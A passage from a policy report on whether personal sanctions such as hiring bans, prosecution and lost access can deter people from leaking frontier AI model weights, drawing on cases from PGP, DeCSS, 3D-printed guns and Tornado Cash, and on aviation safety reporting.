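Bernstein and Junger did better in court than Zimmermann, who never had a ruling in his favour. But the export rules held them back for years, while people all over the world were using Zimmermann's PGP. The rules had much more effect on the two academics, who went to the authorities or the courts first, than on Zimmermann, who published without asking.

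### DVD decryption

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption on DVDs. He had written it with two people who stayed anonymous. Norwegian prosecutors charged him with breaking into protected data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. A court in Oslo acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeal court did the same that December, because he was entitled to access the films on discs he had bought. A few weeks before the second acquittal, he published another program that bypassed the copy protection on music from Apple's iTunes shop.

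Film studios had more success in the United States. They sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and had put DeCSS on its website. In January 2000 a judge ordered him to take it down. He did, but linked to hundreds of other sites that carried it, so the final order that August also banned the links.

The Second Circuit upheld the injunction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The court accepted that DeCSS was partly speech but, as Rozenshtein explains, treated the injunction as a restriction on what the program did, with only an incidental effect on what it expressed.

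Others carried on without him. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, and two programmers at MIT wrote a seven-line version. VideoLAN, an organisation in France, distributes a similar program that free media players still use. Companies found it harder to ignore American courts. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after judges banned its main product.

### Printable guns

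In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. Wilson complied, but people had reportedly downloaded the files about 100,000 times by then, and copies appeared on file-sharing sites.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the Fifth Circuit refused to let it publish while the case continued. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to let it publish the files, but several states then obtained an order blocking the settlement. New Jersey's attorney general sent the organisation a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). Later that year New Jersey made it a crime to give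 such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law-journal article.

The threats changed how Defense Distributed worked. According to *3rd Circuit*, an account by the gun-rights group Buckeye Firearms Association, the organisation first complied with New Jersey's restrictions, then resumed sharing with checks on users' locations and licences. This was a partial success for the state, because Defense Distributed now limited who could download from it.

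The legal dispute continues. In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). The court accepted that the First Amendment can protect computer code, but found that the organisation had not presented enough facts to show that its files were expressive (*Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). It refused a rehearing on 10 April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026).

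Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. The court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). By late September, it had not decided whether to hear the case.

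Thirteen years of legal pressure on Wilson's organisation apparently did little to discourage other designers from publishing. In 2020 Deterrence Dispensed, a loose network whose members mostly use pseudonyms, released the design for a semi-automatic gun that people can make without buying any regulated parts. *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes hobbyists whose designs keep improving and getting easier to build. The magazine's reporter assembled two working guns in an afternoon with an expert's help.

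### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, so an observer can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. It consists of programs called "smart contracts", which carry out transactions automatically on Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change these programs, so nobody can switch them off.

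On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, claiming people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Americans could no longer legally deal with it. Two days later, Dutch police arrested one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev. A year after that, American prosecutors charged his co-founders Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, and the Treasury blocked Semenov's assets.

In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering. He appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody with an ankle monitor to prepare his case. No ruling on the appeal is publicly known.

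In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. She had not ruled when the article appeared, and prosecutors wanted to retry him in October on the undecided charges.

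Storm's supporters say the government is punishing him for writing code. Prosecutors reply that he also ran and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. At the hearing, a prosecutor agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not in itself a crime but suggested that maintaining it might be. The case is therefore only partly comparable to that of someone who posts a file once and has no further involvement.

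In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs. The court reasoned that the Treasury can block only property, and that these programs aren't property because nobody can own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

Use of the service fell sharply while the sanctions applied. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, compared transactions before and after the announcement, using data up to December 2023:

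| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After the sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

The number of new addresses using the service fell too. Many users had relied on its main websites, which went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers. But after many initial withdrawals, most of the pools grew to hold more money than they had before. Users who stayed could still hide their transactions, though they had fewer people to hide among.

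This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the cryptocurrency market could explain part of the fall. It also can't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of Pertsev's arrest, which came almost at the same time. Foreigners could often keep using the service legally, so its use would not have fallen to zero even if every American had obeyed the sanctions.

Brownworth and colleagues also studied "builders", the businesses that assemble Ethereum transactions into batches. A builder can simply leave out transactions that involve Tornado Cash. The share of batches that included them generally rose after the sanctions, even though such batches tended to pay lower fees. The researchers concluded that money was not the motive and that people were acting on principle. But when a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began leaving those transactions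 out. This suggests that even people with principled objections may respond to a legal threat once they believe it is valid. (The Fifth Circuit later overturned that ruling.)

No study appears to have measured how many software developers stopped working on tools like Tornado Cash after it was sanctioned. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed Tornado Cash's code on the day of the sanctions. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted it within weeks, and the Treasury then clarified that publishing the code was legal.

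Developers reacted more clearly in April 2024, after American authorities arrested the founders of Samourai Wallet, another privacy service. Within days, the makers of Phoenix, a Bitcoin wallet, announced that they would withdraw it from American app stores because they were unsure whether the law now covered them. They brought it back a year later, after the Justice Department softened its policy. The company behind Wasabi Wallet stopped running its own mixing service in June 2024, but volunteers used its open-source code to run replacements.

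### Which effects occurred?

| Case | The named person stopped | Others stopped | The software became unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | No | Volunteers carried on; companies weakened the encryption they sold abroad | No |
| Bernstein's and Junger's programs | Yes, for several years | Not known | Online publication had to wait |
| DeCSS | Johansen did not; Corley did | Hobbyists carried on; at least one company closed | No |
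| Printable guns | Partly: Defense Distributed removed files and later restricted downloads | Apparently not | No |
| Tornado Cash | Yes, but its programs no longer needed the founders | Some exchanges, builders and wallet makers did; others carried on | No, though it became harder to use |

The threats worked best on people and companies that had a fixed address and a business to lose and usually consulted lawyers, and worked badly on pseudonymous volunteers, particularly those abroad. The table can't show what would have happened without any threats. There might have been many more gun designers or privacy tools, but Wilson's legal troubles also publicised his files, so there might instead have been fewer.

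Deterring the first release is more valuable for frontier models than for these programs. A volunteer who had never seen DeCSS could write something similar in a few lines, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model's weights at home, because training the model takes an enormous amount of computing power. If a threat stops the few people who can copy the weights, hobbyists can't replace them as they replaced Wilson.

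Removing a leaked model from the main download sites might greatly reduce casual use, as the loss of the main websites probably did for Tornado Cash. Determined users could still pass copies around.

### Would model weights count as speech?

No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech under the First Amendment. If it is, the government could find it much harder to punish researchers who break a rule by publishing their own models.

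Rozenshtein argues that weights are generally not speech. People read source code to learn how a program works, but even an expert can't understand a model by reading billions of numbers. The numbers mainly control what a machine does, so they resemble the object code that the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling for Bernstein. He also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

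Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. For example, the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view of language models. He argues that their weights are data representing a huge collection of human writing, and that developers make editorial choices about what goes into that collection. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He does not think it matters that nobody can read the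 weights directly, since nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either. He would require the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and to tailor it narrowly, a test known as strict scrutiny.

The photograph comparison is weaker than it looks, because a language model produces answers that its developer may never have imagined, while decoding a photograph produces the picture that someone chose to publish. The point about editorial choices is more persuasive, because a developer can deliberately build a model to express a political outlook. Paradis does not extend his argument to models of other things, such as protein folding, so it would be less useful to someone who published a dangerous biology model.

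Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, and that a court would probably accept a licensing scheme for releases even if it did. They think a law making AI research papers secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants advanced AI development halted. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group on the other side of the debate, warned the US government that it might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

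None of this would much help an engineer who steals weights from an employer. Paradis himself says trade-secret law would still apply to language models. A stranger who reposts the stolen file has a better chance in court. Andrew Bunner was one of many people who reposted DeCSS, and the DVD industry sued him in California for spreading a trade secret. In 2003 the state's supreme court held that the First Amendment did not automatically protect him from an order to stop. He won the following year anyway, because so many people had copied the program by the time he was sued that it was no longer a secret.

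## Why might such sanctions work less well on AI researchers?

The threat of being barred from AI work would probably deter a well-paid laboratory employee much more than an anonymous hobbyist or someone in a country that ignored the bar. Drug companies avoid barred people because hiring one puts a product's approval at risk, but most AI companies don't need approval for their products. AI companies have no publicly known list of people to avoid, and they often can't tell who leaked a file. Nobody appears to have been barred from AI work for leaking model weights, so these conclusions rest on a comparison with drug research and on how AI companies hire, monitor and share information.

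### No licence to lose

AI research needs no licence, but the US government has started to look at some models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 allowed developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), a commentator's newsletter. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partner organisations that the government had vetted. If this kind of review became compulsory, the government could require each developer to certify, much as drug companies do, that no barred person had worked on the model. For now the review is voluntary and covers a model's capabilities rather than the people who built it.

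A developer can still cut people off from its own models. In August 2025, news emerged that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's API access because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools in breach of Anthropic's terms, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026). Anthropic said it would let OpenAI keep some access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, so losing one supplier's model didn't stop OpenAI's work.

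Cutting off a researcher's access to computing power would hurt more, but only if they needed a lot of it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip, would provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable, and a barred researcher could rent one. A disqualified doctor, by contrast, can't run a drug trial alone, because a sponsor has to supply the drug.

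Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of AI research. Someone with enough chips and a capable model would then need few human colleagues, so barring them from laboratories would do less to stop their work.

Contracts are a weak substitute for a licence. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had never sued for damages or an injunction. They doubt that copyright protects model weights, because the weights may be purely functional. Some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect, and a contract doesn't bind people who repost the file without ever having agreed to it. Trade-secret law gives developers some protection, but only while the weights remain secret.

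### What would a barred researcher lose?

The best-paid AI researchers have a great deal to lose. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta's technology chief disputed his account. Most engineers earn far less. Nobody appears to have measured how much a leaker's pay falls afterwards, which would depend on whether another laboratory hired them.

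Laboratories are keen to hire from one another. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. AI Central reports that the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $225 billion in one day, after news of the departures and of a delayed model. Neither man had done anything wrong, but a company that wants a researcher that badly might overlook an old leak. California, where many of the laboratories are, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Unless she is barred from such work, a dismissed engineer could start at a rival within weeks. In the earlier worked example, that cut her loss from $800,000 to $40,000.

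However, a rival that keeps its models closed might not want to hire a researcher who published her last employer's weights, because she could do the same again. It can only turn her down for this reason if it knows about the leak. Someone who leaked openly on principle will be notorious, but someone who stole weights quietly, and whose employer avoided publicity, may still look like an excellent candidate. A company that gives its own weights away might not mind either of them very much.

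A researcher on an American work visa who loses their job may also have to leave the country. That is a heavy penalty for someone who has settled in the United States, but not for someone like Linwei Ding, who had already founded a company in Shanghai.

### Finding the right person

A developer that gives the same model to several organisations can put a different fingerprint in each copy. It might slightly change some of the weights in a secret pattern, or train each copy to give an odd answer to a secret question. If the model later appears online, the developer checks for the pattern or asks the question.

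Suppose a developer marks each copy of its model in 200 places, choosing up or down at random for each. Two recipients could compare their copies and scramble the 100 or so places where they differ, but they wouldn't notice the other 100, where their marks agree. Any other recipient's copy has a one-in-two chance of matching at each of those places, so the chance that it matches at all of them is less than one in a trillion trillion. The developer could still identify the pair. If ten recipients worked together, their marks probably wouldn't all agree in any place, and the developer would need a more elaborate scheme.

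A fingerprint is less reliable if the leaker alters the whole file. Further training, or storing the weights less precisely to save space, can blur the small changes that make up the fingerprint. Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, but nobody is known to have tried to remove it. Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the copy, so if 30 people at a university could open the file, or a hacker stole it from them, the developer would know that the university's copy had leaked but not who was responsible.

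Access logs can narrow the search for a culprit, particularly if few people can copy the weights. An investigator might then have perhaps ten suspects instead of 1,000. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's approach, which includes limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own. Researchers would do their ordinary work through interfaces that the company can secure.

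Logs record which account did something, not who was using it, so the account's owner may blame a colleague or an intruder. Similarly, somebody else scanned Ding's badge at Google while he was in China. An employer might dismiss an engineer on the strength of a log, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Someone other than the thief also has to read the logs. Peter Williams, for example, was in charge of an investigation into a leak at the company he was stealing from.

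Developers of hosted models can check their users' identity. Anthropic was introducing checks for "a few use cases" in April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). But when the US government banned foreigners from two of Anthropic's models that June, the company could not verify its users' citizenship at scale and had to cut everybody off, AI Central explains. OpenAI can close a ChatGPT account if its owner shares it or fails to complete an identity check, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do*.

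An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it. The contractor in the Claude Mythos Preview case would presumably have passed one. That would have made her easier to punish, but the developer still wouldn't have known who her friends were unless she named them or it could trace their connections. Requiring a face scan at every login would catch some borrowed accounts, but many requests to these models come from programs, which can't be scanned. Identity checks also wouldn't identify a hobbyist who runs leaked weights at home, because that doesn't require an account.

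### Do laboratories share lists of banned people?

A bar imposed by one employer affects someone's next job only if the new employer hears about it. No laboratory has publicly described sharing a list of banned people with others. The nearest known arrangement is a March 2025 agreement between member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to exchange information about flaws in frontier models, threats to them and the models' most dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participating members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

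Members of the Frontier Model Forum may report "potential threat actors" and may use what they receive for "threat actor profiling", solely for safety and security. They could therefore warn one another about a particular attacker, but it is less clear that they do. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's progress update from February 2026, says that members have shared information of all three kinds, but the examples it gives are security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

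Most of the shared information doesn't relate to individuals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*. In limited circumstances it can include online identifiers, a user's prompts, the model's answers and the times of suspected misuse. An email address might help another laboratory block the same account, but it is much weaker identification than a name checked against a passport, and the banned user can get a new address for free.

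The companies can cooperate against unauthorised users when they have enough to lose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum to help detect distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials reportedly estimate that distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit.

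The Frontier Model Forum's permitted uses of shared information do not include hiring. A laboratory that rejected a job applicant because of a warning received through the Forum would struggle to justify that as threat detection. It could more easily justify refusing the same person vetted access to a dangerous model under the Forum's rules.

#### What the law allows

American competition law would probably let laboratories exchange technical evidence about an attacker. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or customers. It advises AI companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own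 decisions and to consider whether the arrangement excludes anyone.

A joint promise by laboratories never to hire certain people would be much riskier legally. In 2010 the Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. Those agreements held down competition for workers. A court might be more sympathetic to a ban on proven leakers because it would have a security purpose, but a laboratory would be safer receiving the evidence and deciding about each applicant for itself.

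In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "narrow waiver" of competition law for some safety discussions. OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for one, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still showed disagreement about whether existing law was clear enough.

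That dispute is mainly about whether rivals may agree to slow AI development. A warning about a thief is closer to ordinary security work, but the dispute may still make company lawyers nervous about any joint arrangement. Users have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the Associated Press. A person on a ban list could also sue, even if officials had no objection to the list.

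Privacy law would allow some sharing, with conditions. In Europe, the Frontier Model Forum can rely on "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use personal data without consent unless the person's interests outweigh its own. People can ask to see the data, correct it or object to its use. European law is stricter about criminal records, so a private list of convicted leakers would need specific legal authority.

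Employment law mostly punishes false accusations. An employer in California may truthfully tell another why it dismissed someone, but it commits a crime if it uses a misrepresentation to stop a former employee from finding work. If an outside company compiled the list for employers, federal rules on background checks would probably apply. The company would have to take reasonable steps to keep the list accurate, and employers would have to show applicants their entry before rejecting them because of it. A cautious laboratory would therefore want solid proof before naming anybody.

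A closed account isn't proof of that kind, and other laboratories would need to know much more before they refused someone a job. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the number of appeals. These figures don't measure how often the company was wrong, because many people never appeal and Anthropic was reviewing its own decisions.

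### Late penalties and open models

If the FDA bars a doctor several years late, the bar can still protect patients in future trials. But a late bar on someone who has published a model's weights can't undo the release. It protects only future models, and only if the person would otherwise have gained access to one.

The damage a leak does depends partly on what people can already download. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. More specialised measurements in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show a longer lag.

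| What Epoch AI measured | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Working out furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be even longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it acknowledges that its data are imperfect. If Epoch's general figure understated the lag by as much, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

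If open models soon catch up with closed ones, stealing a closed model does less harm and brings the thief less reward. A company that expects to download an equally good model in the autumn has less reason to pay for a stolen one in the summer. But the short lag also gives a leaker an excuse, since the public would soon have had something similar anyway. If a case took as long as Ding's, more than four years from the first upload to the sentence, the court would be punishing someone over a model that open releases had probably overtaken long before.

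Four months can still matter a great deal. A leak of Mythos Preview's weights, for example, would have ended the head start that Anthropic had given defenders. Epoch can also compare only models that somebody has tested, so a leak of a more capable model that a company was keeping to itself could put attackers more than four months ahead.

Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so open models may also fall further behind closed ones if American companies stop the alleged distillation of their models. Each leak would then add more to what is publicly available.

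### Belief and status

An engineer who believes everyone should have powerful AI may accept a penalty that would deter a thief who wanted money. Phil Zimmermann kept working on encryption while prosecutors investigated him, and Cody Wilson spent years in court over printable guns. A conviction could raise a leaker's standing among people who share that belief.

People with strong beliefs can be easier to catch, though. Scher points out that researchers who defied a ban on AI research for ideological reasons might publish their findings or organise events. People who want admiration also need an audience, which may be why members of the Mythos Preview group spoke to Bloomberg. A pseudonym makes such people harder to identify. For example, whoever posted LLaMA's weights could enjoy the attention on 4chan without giving a name.

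Strong beliefs can also discourage leaks. The Indian Express reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, partly because, he said, AI developers genuinely think their work might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Somebody with that fear has a good reason to keep dangerous weights secret. But the threat of dismissal can't deter people who are ready to resign on principle.

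### Why sanctions might work better than this suggests

Very few people are in a position to leak a frontier model, and most of them have excellent careers. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. The low figure counts only technical staff at the leading companies, and the people who can copy a frontier model's weights must be a small fraction even of those. A laboratory could therefore explain the penalty for leaking to everyone concerned in one meeting, whereas a government that wants to deter burglary has to reach a whole population.

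So few companies work at the frontier that half a dozen refusals to hire a researcher could shut them out of the work they care about most, even without a formal bar. They could still run experiments on eight rented chips, but many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. Only large experiments can show whether an idea works at scale, and those need scarce computing power, whose use is also easier to detect. An ambitious researcher might therefore fear exclusion from the big laboratories far more than a fine.

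Scher guesses that if an international agreement made frontier AI research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He expects people to obey partly because they would fear punishment and partly because the work would become shameful and hard to fund. If threats could drive most researchers out of a field, they might well deter leaks too, since leaks are much rarer and most researchers already consider them wrong.

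But Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. It also concerns a different offence. A forbidden research project needs chips, colleagues and investors for months or years, and any colleague or investor might withdraw or report it. An insider working alone could copy a model's weights, perhaps in an afternoon. The estimate is more relevant to a company that wants to publish a forbidden model, since its executives would need many employees to cooperate.

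Even modest deterrence could be valuable. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 5,000 people can copy a model's weights, and each independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year.

| Situation | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| No deterrence | 39% |
| Sanctions deter half of the leakers | 22% |
| Sanctions deter nine in ten | 5% |
| No deterrence, but only 500 people can copy the weights | 5% |
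| Sanctions deter nine in ten, and only 500 people can copy the weights | 0.5% |

Sanctions can be worthwhile even if they don't stop every fanatic. But in this example, limiting access to 500 people does as much good as deterring nine in ten leakers, and a company can limit access without knowing anyone's motives.

Governments could also make leakers more afraid of getting caught. Scher proposes rewarding whistleblowers through a scheme modelled on the US financial regulator's programme. The regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests sting operations to find researchers willing to join a secret project. If governments also used stings against leakers and publicised a few, an engineer offered millions for a model would wonder whether the buyer worked for the FBI.

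### Which people would be deterred?

Sanctions are most likely to deter laboratory staff, who have high pay, shares and a career in a small industry to lose, and whose employers have logs and a list of who could open the model weights. A hiring ban that other laboratories honoured would probably deter most of those tempted by curiosity or a moderate sum. It would be less likely to stop someone with a job waiting abroad, a buyer offering millions or a firm belief that the weights should be public.

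Contractors usually have less to lose from one dismissal, especially if their agency can send them to another client the following week. But many of their likely offences are casual, such as lending a login to a friend, and bring them little benefit. A developer could deter many of these offences by imposing a modest penalty nearly every time, such as requiring suppliers to keep offenders off all its work. It would need to detect borrowed logins much more reliably than anyone appears to have done in the Mythos Preview case.

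Outside researchers often depend on a few developers for vetted access. Someone who studies the dangers of frontier models could lose years of work if those developers turned them away, and their university would be unhappy too. The threat of losing access should work well for hosted models, where the developer can see which account misbehaved. It is weaker for weights held on a shared university computer, where a fingerprint may identify only the department, and for researchers whose work would be just as good on an open model that is four months behind.

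Sanctions would deter anonymous hobbyists least. They have no AI job to lose, and a developer can rarely identify the people who download and repost a file. Legal demands to the main hosting sites would probably reduce casual sharing more than threats against hobbyists. Hobbyists can seldom obtain a frontier model's weights unless somebody else leaks them, so deterring insiders would also cut off most of their supply.

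Among people abroad, the deterrent effect of sanctions depends mostly on where they live and what they want. A researcher in Britain could face prosecution at home or extradition to the United States, and might hope to work for an American laboratory. An engineer in China or Russia with no American assets or travel plans has little reason to fear an American court, and a local employer may welcome the stolen model. Even cutting off access by closing accounts is difficult, because companies in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude have reached it through third countries, according to International Business Times. Keeping the weights out of these people's reach would do much more than threatening to punish them.

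## What harm can personal sanctions do, and how can it be limited?

Fear of personal punishment can lead people to hide mistakes and can discourage researchers from testing models for dangers. Sanctions can also fall on a scapegoat or an innocent person. Punishing only deliberate acts, after a fair hearing, would avoid much of this harm, but it would take longer and leave some offenders unpunished. The best evidence comes from aviation and biology, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The evidence from AI consists of a few cases and researchers' own accounts.

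### Silence after a mistake

Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights into the wrong storage folder and realises the next morning that outsiders could have downloaded them. If she reports it at once, her company can close the folder and check who opened it. If she expects to lose her job over it, she may quietly delete the copy and hope nobody noticed. The prosecution of the plague researcher Thomas Butler, which began with his own report of missing vials, would not encourage her to report the mistake.

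Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. A few months later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards, including their own errors. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the scheme failed because pilots and controllers did not trust the agency that could punish them. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead.

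FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. NASA deletes anything that could identify the people involved and sends the reporter a dated receipt. The FAA doesn't ask for the reports and can't use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
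- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A similar scheme for AI would not protect someone who stole model weights.

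The word "inadvertent" covers less than it seems to. A 1982 appeal court ruling, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, was for many years the "gold standard" for interpreting it, though Rotor & Wing International indicates that this has since changed. In the court's example, someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a coffee cup has acted inadvertently, but someone who chose to leave the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they never meant it to spill. By that test, an engineer who clicked on the wrong folder could keep her immunity, but a colleague who put model weights on his own laptop to work at the weekend could not, even if he never wanted them to leak.

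At first the immunity was much broader and covered everyone involved in an incident once anyone had reported it. NASA received 16,000 reports in less than three years, and more than 11,000 of them involved human error. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms to send in whenever they thought they might have broken a rule.

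Those figures suggest that the FAA lost about a quarter of its cases. But Congressman John Burton pointed out that about 28% of the blocked cases failed because the agency had not checked with NASA within 45 days. Eisenbraun recounts that the two sides reached a compromise in which reporters stayed anonymous, but only the person who filed a report could claim immunity. Pilots went on reporting, and limited immunity seems to have been enough to keep them doing so. NASA's *ASRS* counted more than 558,000 reports by about 2002.

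Denmark offers better evidence that fear of exposure affects reporting. In 1997 its aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports under freedom-of-information law. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996 (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes similar drops in reporting where court cases threatened to expose the people who had reported.

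In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory in civil aviation, made it illegal for officials to disclose reports, and promised not to prosecute people for what they reported. Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a Danish paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The new duty to report could explain some of that rise, but not the earlier fall. More reports also don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

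An AI scheme of this kind would need an independent body to receive reports, as NASA does for aviation, and no such body is publicly known. It could warn a developer that a folder was open without naming the person who had opened it, although in a team of five the manager might guess. The scheme should weaken deterrence only slightly, because careless people do not weigh up whether to commit a crime. A thief might report a theft as an accident, but he would have to do so within days, and his report would at least alert the developer.

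### Warnings about danger

A rule against leaks could also silence employees who want to warn people about a dangerous model. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the law gave him little protection. The usual whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and the dangers that worried him and other employees were not necessarily illegal.

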